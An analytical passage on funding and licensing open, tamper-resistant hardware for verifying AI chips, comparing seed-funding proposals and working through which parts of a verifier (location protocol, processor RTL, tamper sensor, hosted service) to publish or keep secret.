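In its 2025 call, Longview Philanthropy proposed seed funding of $2 million to $10 million for an organisation that would produce working flexHEGs in two to three years, and looked for founders with industry experience of security hardware. There is no sign that anyone founded it. Longview's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* credits its AI team with helping to start the field of hardware-enabled mechanisms in 2025, a much broader claim. PL Network lists a team designing open, tamper-proof computing hardware that has raised philanthropic seed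 money, but nothing connects the team to Longview's proposal.

The seed money would have bought a limited amount of engineering. If an experienced chip engineer costs $250,000 a year, $2 million buys eight person-years and $10 million buys 40. Petrie and Aarne estimated that the open processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, excluding the enclosure and manufacturing. Longview's whole call had the same $2 million to $10 million budget, so one fully funded organisation could have used all of it.

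Other organisations of this kind cost more. Convergent Research, a non-profit that launches them, has secured almost $400 million for almost a dozen of them since 2021, or roughly $35 million each. The US National Science Foundation plans awards of $10 million to $50 million a year for at least four years under its similar Tech Labs programme, according to AIP. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* proposes about $30 million over three years for open verification hardware, which seems more realistic.

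IFP, an American think tank, would accept either a focused research organisation or a programme modelled on DARPA, the military research agency. A DARPA-style programme can pay several teams to try competing designs, while a single organisation can move faster. IFP wants to develop the technology into a mature prototype, agree on open specifications, and leave production to industry. It is still appealing on its page for people to build the project. Britain may be a good place to try, since ARIA (2026) reported in April that it had helped Convergent launch its first two organisations there.

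A design risks going unmaintained when the money runs out and the engineers leave. IFP would involve chip designers and manufacturers from the start, which would help, but somebody must also maintain the design after the organisation closes. A permanent steward with several sources of funding could do this. For example, EEJournal's *lowRISC and partners to deliver commercial quality open source CHERI secure enclave* reports that lowRISC is developing an open security block with support from Google, Rivos and the British government.

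### One project, four sets of terms

Suppose the enclosure company receives $1.5 million to build a complete verifier. It spends $150,000 on a location protocol, $750,000 on the RTL of a guarantee processor, $400,000 on a new tamper sensor for the enclosure, and $200,000 on a hosted service that checks where chips are. The funder wants American regulators and chip owners to use the result, so the funder doesn't need the terms that a treaty between rivals would require.

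| Part | What the company publishes | What it keeps | Protection for the funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location protocol | Specification and example code, at once | Nothing | Royalty-free patent licence that binds later owners |
| Guarantee-processor RTL | Design and tests under Apache 2.0, before manufacture | The product name | $150,000 held back until outsiders rebuild it on an FPGA |
| Enclosure sensor | General principle and results of independent attacks | Drawings, detector positions and alarm thresholds | Price cap; escrow for a second manufacturer |
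| Hosted service | Client software, method of calculating locations, and error rates | Server software, customer records and rules for spotting cheats | Data export; escrow with public release |

The protocol's terms are the easiest to decide. It has no value until chipmakers and server operators adopt it, and the company can earn money from the service that uses it. A delay or a royalty would only give NVIDIA another reason to prefer its own method.

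The licence for the RTL is harder to choose because the RTL takes half the money. Selling exceptions to a reciprocal licence could bring in revenue, but it would discourage chipmakers and let those that paid hide their changes. Apache 2.0 also lets chipmakers hide changes, so the company should let only unmodified versions use the product name. The grant should pay the full cost of the RTL, including maintenance for the first few years, because the company will have no exclusive product to sell. Starting from OpenTitan or Caliptra would save money and reduce how much original work the company gives away.

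Publishing the sensor's design would help attackers and remove the company's best source of profit, so access terms suit it better. If the company stops supplying sensors, the escrow agent should release the drawings to a manufacturer the funder has approved, under a confidentiality agreement. Publishing them would solve the supply problem but weaken the enclosures already in use. If the sensor later becomes part of a treaty, rival inspectors will need to see the drawings too.

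The company can sell the service every month, so it can keep most of the server software private. Customers still need to know how the service turns response times into a location and how often it is wrong, which NVIDIA doesn't disclose for its own tool. Anyone should be able to run a competing service with the published protocol. If the company stops operating for six months, its server software should become public, but customers should get their location records back.

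The engineers have to plan how to keep the published and secret parts separate. The guarantee processor has to read the tamper sensor, so its public firmware could easily contain the secret alarm thresholds. The company can instead put the thresholds in a separate signed file that it loads at the factory. Outsiders can then build and check the firmware without learning how hard they can press on the enclosure before the device erases the keys.
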